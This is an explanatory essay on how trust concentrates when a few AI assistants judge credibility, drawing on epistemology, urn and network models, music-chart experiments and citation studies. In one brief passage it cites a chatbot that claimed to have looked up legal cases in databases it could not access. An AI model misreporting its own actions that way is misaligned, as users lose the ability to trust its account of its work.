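# Concentration of trust when a few AI systems judge what is true

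## What it means to let an AI system judge what is true

A person reads a surprising story on an unfamiliar news site. They paste the link into an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and ask whether the site is reliable. The assistant replies that the site is small, favours one party and has published false stories before. The person then disbelieves the story. They have not looked up who owns the site or read the false stories, and they do not know how the assistant reached its answer.

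People already use AI assistants to judge what is true, though not yet in large numbers. In the Digital News Report 2026, a survey of 45 markets, 33% said they use chatbots to check the reliability of news sources, The Decoder reported. This use ranked especially high where press freedom is weak, as in Hong Kong and Turkey, and where trust in news is low, as in Hungary and Romania. The 33% is probably a share of only those who get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute, which publishes the survey, put weekly use for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% a year earlier. In the United States, 15% of adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*).

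The assistant in the scene made a *credibility judgment*, a verdict on whether a claim, document or source deserves belief. Users of the social network X asked its built-in assistant "Grok, is this true?" thousands of times a day, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* (2026), an essay on AI as a centralizing technology. Questions from a single day included whether air-conditioning firms mark up refrigerant by 1,000 to 2,000 percent (true) and whether Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030 (false).

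An *arbiter* is a person, institution or system whose credibility judgments others accept without checking them. An assistant is a research tool for someone who asks it about a site and then opens the pages it cites, but it becomes an arbiter if they stop at the answer. Surveys give only a rough idea of how often people stop there. In Haner's survey, 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, so many of them do not believe everything they read. But in Rainie and Anderson's May 2026 poll, reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), 39% of people who use language models (the AI systems behind these assistants) said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

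An arbiter has *epistemic authority* when people treat its word as a reason for belief, whether or not it deserves that standing. This definition leaves open whether the authority belongs to an AI assistant, the *model* (the trained system) it runs on, or the *provider* (the company that builds the model). Several assistants can run on the same model.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is generally sceptical of grand claims for AI, predicted in a talk that many people could come to treat chatbots as a "truth oracle" in about a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026: *'AI Snake Oil' author sees chatbots evolving into a 'truth oracle'*). He said that virtually all plain factual questions, such as who is running for an office, are moving in that direction, but that the shift is neither inevitable nor necessarily good.

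### Why people rely on judges they cannot check

The person in the scene is not necessarily lazy, for reasons the philosopher John Hardwig gave in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He began by listing beliefs he held without having evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalled because the carburetor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was of a particular harmless-sounding kind. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

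He had a different sort of reason. A layperson (B) has good reasons to believe that an expert (A) has good reasons to believe a claim (*p*). Hardwig held that this makes B's belief in *p* rational, even though B has no evidence for *p* itself. B only has evidence that A has done the necessary inquiry and knows the subject. B's learning of A's work does not strengthen the case for *p*. A chain of such appeals, in which B trusts C and C trusts A, is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence for *p*.

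A layperson cannot avoid relying on an expert by checking the expert's work, because checking it well would mostly require knowing what the expert knows. The layperson can ask other experts, as patients do when they ask one doctor about another, but must then trust those experts too. Hardwig concluded that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself, and that someone who insisted on judging everything alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

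Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example was a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places then divided up the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper.

He did allow laypeople some grounds for refusing to defer to an expert, who may have a stake in the outcome, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson because a fellow expert can test the argument directly. Someone who asks an assistant about a news site is in the layperson's position, and questions about who controls the assistant are among the few they can usefully ask.

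Whether Hardwig's argument extends to machines is disputed. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus concluded that the usual ways of assessing an unfamiliar source do not readily apply to chatbots. He argued that a chatbot has a model of how people talk but no independent connection to the world they talk about, so it could not be an authority. Magnus wrote in 2023 and 2024, and one of his examples was a chatbot that claimed to have looked up legal cases in databases it could not access. His claim about chatbots' lack of connection to the world is now dated. Current assistants search the web, retrieve documents and run code, as Narayanan pointed out in the talk that Lichtenberg covered, so the chain from the user can reach a page written by someone who did the inquiry.

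Another of Magnus's objections has held up better. Engineers change a chatbot between conversations, sometimes without announcing it, so a user may have judged its reliability from a version that no longer exists. If a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, the user cannot tell whether the engineers improved it generally or patched that one answer.

People may grant authority to an assistant partly because they cannot see how it works. The anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari argue this in Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026) by comparing assistants to older oracles. In one Hindu practice, the questioner puts a finger on a random square of a 15-by-15 grid, and a fixed counting rule selects a verse of scripture as the answer. Nobody can explain how the random choice connects to the answer, which makes the answer seem disinterested. The comparison probably fits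 questions about whether a website is reliable less well than questions about how to live, because a user asking about a website can at least ask for sources.

### What agreement among judges is worth

Hardwig later described the layperson's trust as at least partly blind. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought this overstated how blind that trust has to be. He argued that a novice comparing two rival experts can look at how each responds to the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, each one's ratings and credentials, what interests might bias them, and how often each has been right before.

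He thought track records might be the best of these. Someone living in 2000 cannot check the statement that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day can. If a forecaster keeps making statements that nobody else can check at the time and that later prove right, a novice may infer that the forecaster is an expert, even without understanding the subject. This works for an AI assistant when its answers are tested, as when a program runs or a repair holds. Its verdict on a news site is seldom tested, so a person who disbelieved a story because of that verdict will probably never learn whether the site was reliable.

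Asking a second and a third assistant, and seeing whether they agree, seems like the natural substitute. Goldman showed when such agreement helps. His first example was a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers there are, their agreement adds no support to what the guru says, even if each follower is exactly as accurate as he is.

The argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a degree of belief in the light of evidence. Let H be a claim and X a judge who accepts it. X's acceptance should multiply a listener's odds on H by

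P(X accepts H, if H is true) ÷ P(X accepts H, if H is false).

If a second judge, Y, also accepts H, the listener multiplies again, by

P(Y accepts H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y accepts H, given that X does and H is false).

Suppose X accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X is then four times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, so a listener who began at even odds should be 80% confident in a claim X accepts. If Y is just as accurate, judges independently and also accepts the claim, the odds rise fourfold again to 16 to 1, or about 94% confidence. If Y simply copies X, it accepts whatever X accepts, true or false, so the listener should stay at 80%.

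This can happen even if Y is not a perfect copy of X. If Y follows X only 40% of the time, but equally often whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is still 1. Goldman called such a judge a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds something only if it is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Partial independence is enough for this, so Y might have separate evidence, like a second eyewitness, or might hear X's reasons and look hard for flaws in them before agreeing.

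Goldman discusses a reply from fellow philosopher John Pollock, who proposed that a novice with no information about whether experts are independent may assume they are and simply count them. Goldman rejected this default because people who work in one field are so often influenced by the same third party. The default looks even weaker for AI models. The Argument points out that the few leading developers train on substantially overlapping data, use similar methods and hire from the same few thousand people. That is a reason to expect that their models are not independent, and researchers have since measured how often different models make the same mistakes.

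### How a reputation can feed itself

Goldman distinguished being an expert from being a *reputational* expert, someone widely believed to be an expert. A novice usually sees only the reputation, and the most visible basis for an AI assistant's reputation is that many people use it.

Suppose ten people test an assistant carefully and like it. A thousand more adopt it because those ten did, and a million because the thousand did. By Goldman's arithmetic, a newcomer has the evidence of ten tests. If the newcomer counts each of the million users as a separate recommendation, they will join with far more confidence than the tests justify. The next person may then count them as one more recommendation. This is *cumulative advantage*, in which whatever is ahead gains faster because it is ahead. The size of the lead depends on how much weight people give to popularity relative to their own impressions.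 Researchers can write this relation as a formula and test it by experiment.

Real users do not just follow other users. They also leave products that disappoint them, so a large and lasting audience is some evidence of quality. But while people notice when an assistant is slow, its code fails or its recipe goes wrong, they rarely find out that it misjudged a newspaper's credibility. Users can therefore come to trust an assistant on tasks they can't check because it did well on tasks they can. This is partly reasonable, since skill at one task is often a sign of skill at another. Still, market pressure may do little to correct the assistant's judgments of credibility, even where it corrects everything else about the product.

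### Audience, verdicts and evidence

Saying that trust is "concentrated" in AI can mean several things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The *audience* is concentrated when most people ask the same assistant. This is the kind of concentration that market-share figures describe and that cumulative advantage among users affects most directly.

The *verdicts* are concentrated when different models give the same answer to the same question. This does no harm if the answer is right, but if the models share a mistake, a user who consults three assistants gets the same error three times and wrongly believes they have checked it.

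The *evidence* is concentrated when the answers rest on the same few sources. In October 2026 The Washington Post found that an obscure website run by one person had become a key source for chatbots' answers about the American midterm elections, as Chua recounts in *Where Truth Lies* (2026). The site happened to suit the way language models take in pages, and some of its errors turned up in chatbot answers, though nobody had set out to deceive. ChatGPT's citations of the site fell sharply after the Post raised the matter, and Copilot's fell once the story ran, but citations by Anthropic's assistant rose. Several competing companies had relied on one person's work, and counting their users would not have revealed it.

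Trust can also be concentrated in one popular assistant that gives different people different answers. The Argument treats this as the main objection to its own thesis, since a user can get a chatbot to produce the best case for or against almost anything. It replies that varied output does not decentralize production, and draws a comparison with the printing press, which produced books of every opinion while gatekeepers still controlled what got printed. The reply is fair with respect to ownership. But an assistant acts as an arbiter of credibility only when users ask it for a verdict, not when they ask it for arguments to support one side.

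Cases can be compared using the *concentration index*, the sum of the squared shares, which economists call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If three assistants have 50, 30 and 20 percent of users, the index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. This is also the chance that two users picked at random ask the same assistant. One divided by the index gives the *effective number*. Here it is about 2.6, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal competitors. Three equal assistants would give 3, and a monopoly would give 1.

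The same calculation works for verdicts and evidence. Suppose the largest and smallest of these assistants call a site reliable, the middle one calls it unreliable, and all three rely on the same web page about the site.

| What is counted | Shares | Concentration index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience: users of each assistant | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Verdicts: users who receive each answer | 70%, 30% | 0.58 | 1.7 |
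| Evidence: users whose answer rests on each source | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

A low effective number means that more depends on the leading arbiter being right, but it is not bad in itself. One accurate arbiter would serve people better than ten careless ones. The Argument offers some hope that a few AI systems could restore a common set of facts after years of fragmentation on social media, though it adds that what people agree on may not be true.

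Comparing an AI assistant with a music chart or a credit-rating agency requires asking the same three questions about each. The first is what strengthens the leader's position, which could be reputation, habit, a default setting or better quality. The second is what limits it, such as rivals, rules, or users who can see for themselves that it has failed. The third is what happens when it is wrong or captured.

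*Capture* means control or influence that shifts an arbiter's verdicts toward the interest of an owner, a customer, a government or an outside manipulator. It need not involve lying. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader would have had trouble finding the bias in any one company-sponsored study. The pattern appeared only when someone compared many studies by sponsor, which was possible because drug companies were not the only sponsors.

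## Music charts and product ratings: how early leads grow

Music charts, bestseller lists and star ratings show customers what earlier customers chose. Someone who buys a book because it is number one has accepted a verdict they did not check, so a chart is a mild arbiter. It is also the easiest arbiter to experiment on. Songs and online petitions are inexpensive and plentiful, so a researcher can give some of them a head start at random and watch what happens, which nobody can do with newspapers or AI companies.

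The newcomer in Goldman's arithmetic counted every existing user as a separate recommendation. A simple mathematical model of this habit uses coloured balls.

### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each draw can stand for a customer choosing between two identical products, where the chance of picking each product equals its current share of sales.

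The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues in a row are just as likely, so the chance of one of each is also 1/3. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four.

After a third draw, the possible contents of the urn are again equally likely. The urn can reach three reds out of five from three reds and a blue by drawing the blue (1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12), or from two of each by drawing a red (1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6). These add up to 1/4, and each of the other three possible contents also has a chance of 1/4. After n draws, every number of reds from 1 to n + 1 is equally likely. In the long run, red's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

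The shares in any single urn still settle down. The first draw moves red's share by 17 percentage points, while the hundredth moves it by less than one. A customer who arrives late may see red holding a steady 83% and look for the reason red is better, although the two products are identical. The colour drawn first ends up with the majority three times out of four. The concentration index of the two shares averages 2/3 in the long run, which corresponds to 1.5 effective products in a market that has two.

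Chance affects the final share less when the urn starts with more balls. With ten of each colour, red's final share falls between 29% and 71% in 95% of runs. The starting balls are like customers who chose for themselves before anyone published a count.

### When popularity pulls harder

The urn assumes that a product's chance of the next sale is proportional to its sales so far. A more general rule makes that chance proportional to kᵃ, where k is the product's current sales and a measures how strongly people follow popularity. If a leader has 80 sales and its only rival has 20, the leader's chance of the next sale is 80% when a = 1 and about 94% when a = 2.

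| a | Leader's odds against the rival | Chance that the next person picks the leader | What tends to happen to the 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | Falls quickly towards half |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 67% | Falls towards half |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | Stays where it is |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94% | Grows towards 100% |

At a = 0.5, the next person is twice as likely to choose the leader as the other option, but the leader's share falls because 67% of newcomers is less than the 80% it already has. Evidence that people follow the crowd therefore does not show that a lead will last unless they choose the leader at least in proportion to its share.

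In many markets new competitors keep arriving. Krapivsky, Redner and Leyvraz solved that version of the problem in *Connectivity of Growing Random Networks* (2000), using a model of a network that grows one site at a time. Each new site links to one older site, chosen with a probability proportional to kᵃ, where k is the number of links the older site has. This is usually called *preferential attachment*, and the historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already applied it to scientific papers in the 1970s.

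The size of the biggest site depends strongly on a. In a network of a million sites, ignoring constant factors, the leader has about 190 links when a is 0.5 and about 1,000 when a is 1. When a is above 1, it has nearly all of them. When a is above 2, only a finite number of sites ever link to anything other than the leader, however large the network grows, and there is some chance that the first site receives every link. By the formula of Krapivsky and colleagues, that chance is 27% when a is 3. *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment* later gave rigorous proofs for a above 1.

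The borderline case, a = 1, produces a *power law*, in which sites with ten times as many links are about a thousand times rarer. A few sites have very many links, and a great many have hardly any. But even the largest site's share shrinks as the network grows, since 1,000 links out of a million is only 0.1%. In the urn, where nobody new could enter, the leader's share held steady. Continual entry therefore limits a leader's share, provided that sites attract new links no more than in proportion to the links they already have.

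Older sites have more links on average, even if they are no better than newer ones. At a = 1, a site that joined when the network was a hundredth of its present size has an average of ten links, while one that joined when it was half its present size has 1.4.

It is hard to estimate *a* from data on a real market. Krapivsky and colleagues noted that for any *a* between about 0.8 and 1, the predicted numbers of sites with up to 1,000 links look much alike. A snapshot of popularity may therefore not show whether a lead will erode or last.

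### Quality, and products that improve with use

So far, all the competitors have been equally good. In 2001 the physicists Ginestra Bianconi and Albert-László Barabási modeled a growing network in which each site has a fixed *fitness*, η, and its chance of gaining a new link is proportional to η × k, where k is the number of links it already has. In this model, a fitter newcomer can overtake an older site.

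Under proportional growth, a much better newcomer catches up with an established rival fairly soon, but a slightly better one may never do so in practice. Suppose a newcomer with one follower enters against a rival with 100, and both grow at their average rates. If the newcomer is twice as fit, it draws level when each has 10,000 followers. If it is 1.5 times as fit, they draw level at a million each. If it is only 10% fitter, they draw level at 10²² followers each, more than a trillion times the world's population.

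Fitness can also concentrate a market. Bianconi and Barabási found that, for some distributions of fitness, the fittest site keeps a lasting fraction of all links, however many competitors join. A leader can therefore dominate on merit. But if a product's popularity attracts new users more than proportionally, a fitter competitor may still lose ground. With a = 2 and the 80–20 split above, the smaller product has to be more than four times as fit to stop losing ground.

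In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled a different route to dominance, in which a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose half of customers value technology A at 10 units more than B, and the other half prefer B by the same amount. They arrive in random order, and each purchase adds one unit to the chosen technology's value for all later customers.

As long as neither technology leads by more than 10 purchases, everyone buys their favourite, and the gap between the two changes at random, as if by coin toss. Once A leads by 11, even buyers who naturally prefer B do better with A, so B never sells again. Arthur called this *lock-in*. With these numbers, it happens after 121 purchases on average, and nobody can predict which technology will win. If purchases did not make a technology more valuable to later buyers, each technology's share would settle at about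 half.

The worse technology can win. Suppose everyone agrees that A is worth 10 to its first user and B only 4, but that every ten further users add 1 to A's value and 3 to B's. After 100 users, B would be worth 34 and A only 20. Customers will still choose A every time, since no early customer wants to accept a less valuable product so that B can improve for later ones. Lock-in is harder to correct than a popular misjudgment because it can happen even when nobody is gullible or badly informed. The section on who people ask covers whether AI assistants improve with use in this way.

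### The Music Lab

To test whether a song became a hit because it was what people wanted, one would have to rerun history and see whether the same song won again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this on a small scale in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

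The songs had to be unknown. According to the paper's supplement, Salganik and colleagues drew about 200 bands at random from the paying members of a music site, removed any that toured widely or had many visitors, and used 48 of the 51 that agreed to take part. Two people who knew popular music well recognised none of the bands. When the researchers asked participants about similar bands, they included an invented one called Peter on Fire, and 14% said they had heard of it.

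The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine separate "worlds". In the independent world, visitors saw only the names of bands and songs. In the other eight, they also saw how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent world.

In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, with 7,192, the eight influence worlds listed them from most to least downloaded, like a chart. Salganik and Watts (2009) reported in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that in the grid, about 20% of visitors tried the song that was then most popular, against about 7% for a song of average popularity. In the chart, nearly half tried the top song and about 5% tried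 one from the middle. The median visitor listened to only one song, so the first click mattered a good deal.

All sixteen influence worlds were more unequal than the independent worlds, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all. The influence worlds ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the chart. The independent world in the chart version scored 0.19. Salganik and Watts likened the gap between grid and chart to the gap in income inequality between France and Nigeria. The difference between grid and chart came from changing the layout of one web page and sorting the songs by popularity.

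The hits also differed from world to world. Watts wrote in The New York Times Magazine in 2007 that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th in the independent world, first in one influence world and 40th in another. The differences between worlds were about 50% larger in the chart than in the grid, though this comparison fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

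Averaging over several histories removed most of the luck. A song's average rank across the eight grid worlds correlated at 0.93 with its average rank across the eight chart worlds (1 would be a perfect match). Quality clearly affected how songs ranked, but a real market has only one history, so no one can tell from it how much of a song's success came from quality and how much from luck.

A third experiment suggests that luck matters less when people listen to more songs. Salganik and Watts repeated the chart version with 2,930 older and more international participants, who each listened to about twice as many songs. The inequality was about the same, but the two influence worlds differed less in which songs became popular. The researchers suspected that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed. Participants who sampled widely were still influenced by the chart, but they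 also added more independent judgments to it.

### Handing out success at random

Music Lab visitors knew they were in a study and had little at stake. Other researchers studied the same question on working websites, where an item with high ratings may simply be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, addressed this problem by randomly giving some comments on a social news site a first up or down vote.

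A false up-vote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. False down-votes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explained in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some users responded to a negative vote by adding their own, while others corrected it, and the two effects cancelled out. Users were evidently more willing to defend a comment they thought had been treated unfairly than to vote down one with an unearned point. By following the same users over time, the researchers also found that part of the up-vote's effect was a real change in opinion, beyond any increase in voting by people who already liked the comment.

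Because of this asymmetry, a manipulator trying to capture a site like this one would do better to praise an ally than to attack a rival, and other users would then do much to raise the ally's rating further.

*Success Breeds Success Up to a Point* (Healy, 2014) describes a 2014 test of whether a bigger push produces a bigger lead. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues picked similar projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, reviews on the review site Epinions, petitions on Change.org and editors on Wikipedia. They gave early success to some of them, chosen at random.

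*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports results from experiments on Kickstarter and Epinions. On Kickstarter, researchers gave zero, one or four donations to projects that nobody had yet backed. Projects given four donations went on to attract 8.16 times as many donations as those given none, but only 1.91 times as many as those given one, a difference that was not statistically significant. These ratios imply that the first donation alone multiplied later donations about fourfold. Even so, the number of projects that reached their funding goals differed between the groups by no more than chance could explain. On Epinions, reviews given four positive ratings went on to receive 1.19 times as many further positive ratings as reviews given none, and slightly fewer than reviews given one.

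So the first success helped far more than the next three. Stony Brook University's *Study Shows Success Breeds Success* reported the same pattern for the research project as a whole: greater initial success did not bring greater success afterwards. Under the earlier rule, this looks like a value of *a* below 1. Visitors may take one donation as a sign that somebody takes a project seriously, and three more donations may add little to that impression.

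The effect was weaker still for petitions. The 2014 team found no significant effect of free signatures in a test with 200 Change.org petitions. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues tried again with 400 closely matched petitions and a wider range of free signatures, and this time more signatures attracted more signers. But they concluded in *Success Breeds Success in Collective Political Behavior* that the effect was small and that visible counts may play only a minor part in the success of such campaigns.

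Reputation matters differently when buyers risk money on goods they can't inspect. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched pairs of vintage postcard lots, one lot under his own well-rated name and the other under a new name. Buyers were willing to pay more for the lots sold under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price.

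The same man was selling equivalent postcards, so buyers got only reassurance for the extra money. In an earlier version of the paper, Resnick and colleagues estimated that a premium of roughly this size was reasonable given the risk of being cheated. They also found that one or two negative ratings had no effect on a newcomer's prices, which is surprising for sellers with so few positive ones. An honest newcomer on eBay could overcome the handicap with a discount of about 8% and build a record, but a newcomer can't undercut rivals whose product is already free.

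### Whether quality recovers

In 2008 Salganik and Watts reported a much harsher test than small random gifts, in which they turned the Music Lab's chart upside down. After a start-up period, they swapped the download counts and list positions of the most and least popular songs, then those of the second and 47th, and so on. From then on, only real downloads were added to the counts, so later visitors could restore the old order or confirm the false one.

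Salganik and Watts concluded that for most songs the false popularity became real. The very best songs recovered, but the inverted chart weakened the link between quality and success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Visitors who saw bad songs at the top seem to have lost interest in the rest.

Van de Rijt read the same data more hopefully. The swap put the worse song ahead in 20 of the 24 pairs, and all 20 of these false leads shrank during the experiment. The original number one started at the bottom of a scrolling list, with the least popular song at the top. Among the second half of visitors, it still got more downloads than that song in both inverted worlds, 75 to 74 in one and 99 to 58 in the other.

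The disagreement is mostly about how long a false lead lasts. According to Van de Rijt, it lasts only if each new person's chance of choosing the inferior option is at least as large as that option's share so far. In his example, 15% of people would choose option A over B if left alone, but 95% of the early ones happened to choose A. If the next people weigh the crowd and their own taste equally, they choose A 55% of the time. A's overall share then falls, which makes later people less likely to choose it, and B eventually overtakes it.

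He checked this condition against several older experiments. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's study from the 1950s, actors gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and 37% of subjects' answers went along with a unanimous group. This fell to 9% when a single person gave the right answer. In another experiment, subjects who were paid to guess which of two urns a ball came from could see all the earlier guesses. When about 90% of these were wrong, 77% of the next guesses were wrong too, and when 64% were wrong, 57% were. The subjects copied one another, but never enough to sustain an error. They would have earned slightly more by trusting the crowd further, but their reluctance to do so gave later guessers better information.

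Van de Rijt then ran his own experiment with 5,068 online participants, and continued it long enough to see how the process ended. Participants chose between two options in each of seven pairs, which included wallpapers, pieces of music, film stars running for president and ideas for helping the environment. He gave the less favoured option in each pair a false lead of about 93%. The first 100 people chose that option about half the time, but by the end the other option had a majority in all seven pairs.

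Two features of this design favoured recovery. The false lead was little more than a hundred invented votes, which about 3,450 real participants could soon outnumber, and everyone saw both options side by side. In a further version, reported in the appendix, van de Rijt removed the second feature by showing each newcomer only the options that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same one, the newcomer had no choice and the computer recorded another vote for it.

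The effect of this change can be worked out. Let p be the inferior option's share and q the chance that someone who sees both options picks it. The next vote goes to the inferior option with a chance of

p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

This is greater than p whenever q is more than one half. Under the original rule, a 93% lead could survive only if 93% of newcomers endorsed the leading option. Here only 13% of newcomers would see a real choice, and a bare majority of them would be enough to sustain the lead. This happened in two of the seven pairs. Among people who had a choice, 54% took the less favoured election candidate and 55% the less favoured green idea, compared with 40% and 31% among people who saw no counts. Both inferior options locked in. In the other five pairs, people's judgment still favoured the better option, but it had far fewer opportunities to affect the outcome.

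An ordinary ranked list falls between these extremes, since the unpopular options are available but far down. When van de Rijt reanalyzed the 2006 Music Lab data, he found that popularity matched quality better in the second half of downloads than in the first in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. He judged the recovery nearly complete. That is fair for the grid, where the correlation averaged 0.78 in the second half, close to the 0.79 expected if people ignored the download counts. In the chart, which sorted songs by popularity, it averaged only 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75, and the match worsened in one world. Sorting by popularity seems to slow the correction without stopping it.

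Van de Rijt acknowledged that someone who can distort the counts may profit before the crowd recovers. A slow recovery can give a manipulator enough time, because a song may have only a few weeks to become a hit, and a petition or a rumour about an election may have less time.

### Recommender systems

*Recommender systems* choose much of what customers see in online shops and on streaming services by picking a few products for each person from a huge catalogue. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar argued that common designs could hurt obscure products, although many people had expected these systems to help such products by matching them with customers who have rare tastes. A system that learns from past sales has little data on a product that has hardly sold, so it recommends products that already sell.

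Fleder and Hosanagar's basic argument is similar to the urn model. Suppose two products are equally appealing, customers follow the recommendation system's advice 20% of the time, and the system always recommends the product that has sold more. The leader gets half of the 80% of purchases that customers choose for themselves and all of the 20% that follow the advice, so its share settles at 60%. Which product gets the 60% is a matter of luck. Fleder and Hosanagar also showed that each customer could discover new products while overall sales became more concentrated, because the system might recommend the same new products to everyone.

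A large experiment later confirmed them. Dokyun Lee and Hosanagar (2019) randomly varied whether more than a million users of a North American retailer's website saw recommendations of the "customers who bought this also bought" kind. The recommendations made sales more concentrated. Niche products also sold more, but popular products gained by a larger proportion, so the niche products lost market share.

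David Holtz and colleagues (2020) found the reverse on the music service Spotify. They recommended podcasts to some users based on their listening history, and to others based on what was most popular with people of similar age and background. The personal recommendations raised listening by 29%. Each user's range of podcasts narrowed by about 12%, while the range across all users widened by 6%.

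These results conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with none, and Holtz and colleagues compared personal recommendations with something like a chart. It is quite possible that a recommender concentrates attention more than leaving people to search for themselves, but less than showing everyone the same bestsellers. In either case, the system's owner decides how much exposure each product gets, which van de Rijt's last experiment suggests is the stronger influence, so the owner could favour a product without faking any votes.

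### How far quality limits luck

Much of the remaining disagreement between Van de Rijt and the Music Lab researchers arises because they measured different things. Van de Rijt looked at the order of the options and found that the better one usually ends up ahead. The Music Lab researchers looked at shares of downloads and found that influence makes the gaps between songs much larger than differences in quality would, by an amount that varies from one run to the next. Both findings can be true of the same market, where a slightly better song may well come first, but with several times the audience it would have had if people had chosen alone.

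When the market leader acts as an arbiter of what is true, the size of its lead may matter more than the order in which competitors rank. Suppose the best of five competitors leads with 30% of the audience, and social influence then raises its share to 80%. The ranking is still fair, but the leader's mistakes now reach 80% of the audience instead of 30%.

The ranking by quality recovered best where people could try things easily, see the alternatives and judge them immediately. A listener needs only a few minutes to decide whether a song is dull. The eBay buyers could not examine the postcards before paying, so they relied on the seller's reputation. People who ask whether a news site is reliable are more like those buyers than like the listeners.

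"Quality" also has a narrow meaning in the Music Lab and in van de Rijt's study, where the better option was by definition the one that more people chose when they could not see others' choices. No better standard is available for songs and wallpaper. But a crowd that corrects itself in this sense only returns to what its members would have thought separately, so if most of them would have believed a false story on their own, the same process leads them back to believing it.

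## Citations: how science decides which papers to trust

When scientists cite an earlier paper for a result, they usually take that result on trust. They rarely repeat the experiment, and often they couldn't. The 99 physicists who wrote the paper Hardwig discusses couldn't check one another's work either. Readers, hiring committees and funders treat citations as a sign of good work, so a much-cited paper becomes easier to trust and to cite again.

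A raw citation count includes citations that don't endorse the cited paper. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the citations in 1,746 papers from language-technology conferences in 2025. About 21% supported the citing author's point, 19% disputed the earlier work or contrasted it with the author's own, and 60% only mentioned it as background.

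In the chains of trust that Hardwig described, a paper can be many citations away from the evidence. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one claim about the cause of a muscle disease through 242 papers and 675 citations. Authors had cited papers that supported the claim more than papers that weakened it, and many who repeated it had no data of their own, so anyone counting the papers that agreed would have badly overestimated the evidence.

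### The Matthew effect

The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), argued that scientists give too much credit to colleagues who are already famous. The title refers to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have. Merton drew mainly on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates and on scientists' letters, diaries and biographies. He recounts that the physicist Lord Rayleigh submitted a paper to the British Association, but his name was missing from it. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning that Rayleigh had written it.

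Merton saw some benefit in this. Scientists face far more papers than they can read, and a famous name helps them decide where to look, so an eminent scientist's discovery spreads faster. But it disadvantages people in what he called the forty-first chair. The French Academy has only forty seats, so someone as good as its members always goes without the title, and the last person admitted may barely differ in ability from the first person left out.

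In 1965 the historian Derek de Solla Price used an early edition of the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which, to count the citations that papers received in 1961. About 35% of existing papers received none that year, 49% received one, and about 1% received six or more. Among the more frequently cited papers, those with ten times as many citations were roughly 300 to 1,000 times rarer.

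In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), Price proposed that citations accumulate by preferential attachment, as in the music charts. The differences are that each new paper cites many older ones, and that every paper starts with one imaginary citation so that new papers have a chance of being cited. In this model, a year without citations carries no penalty.

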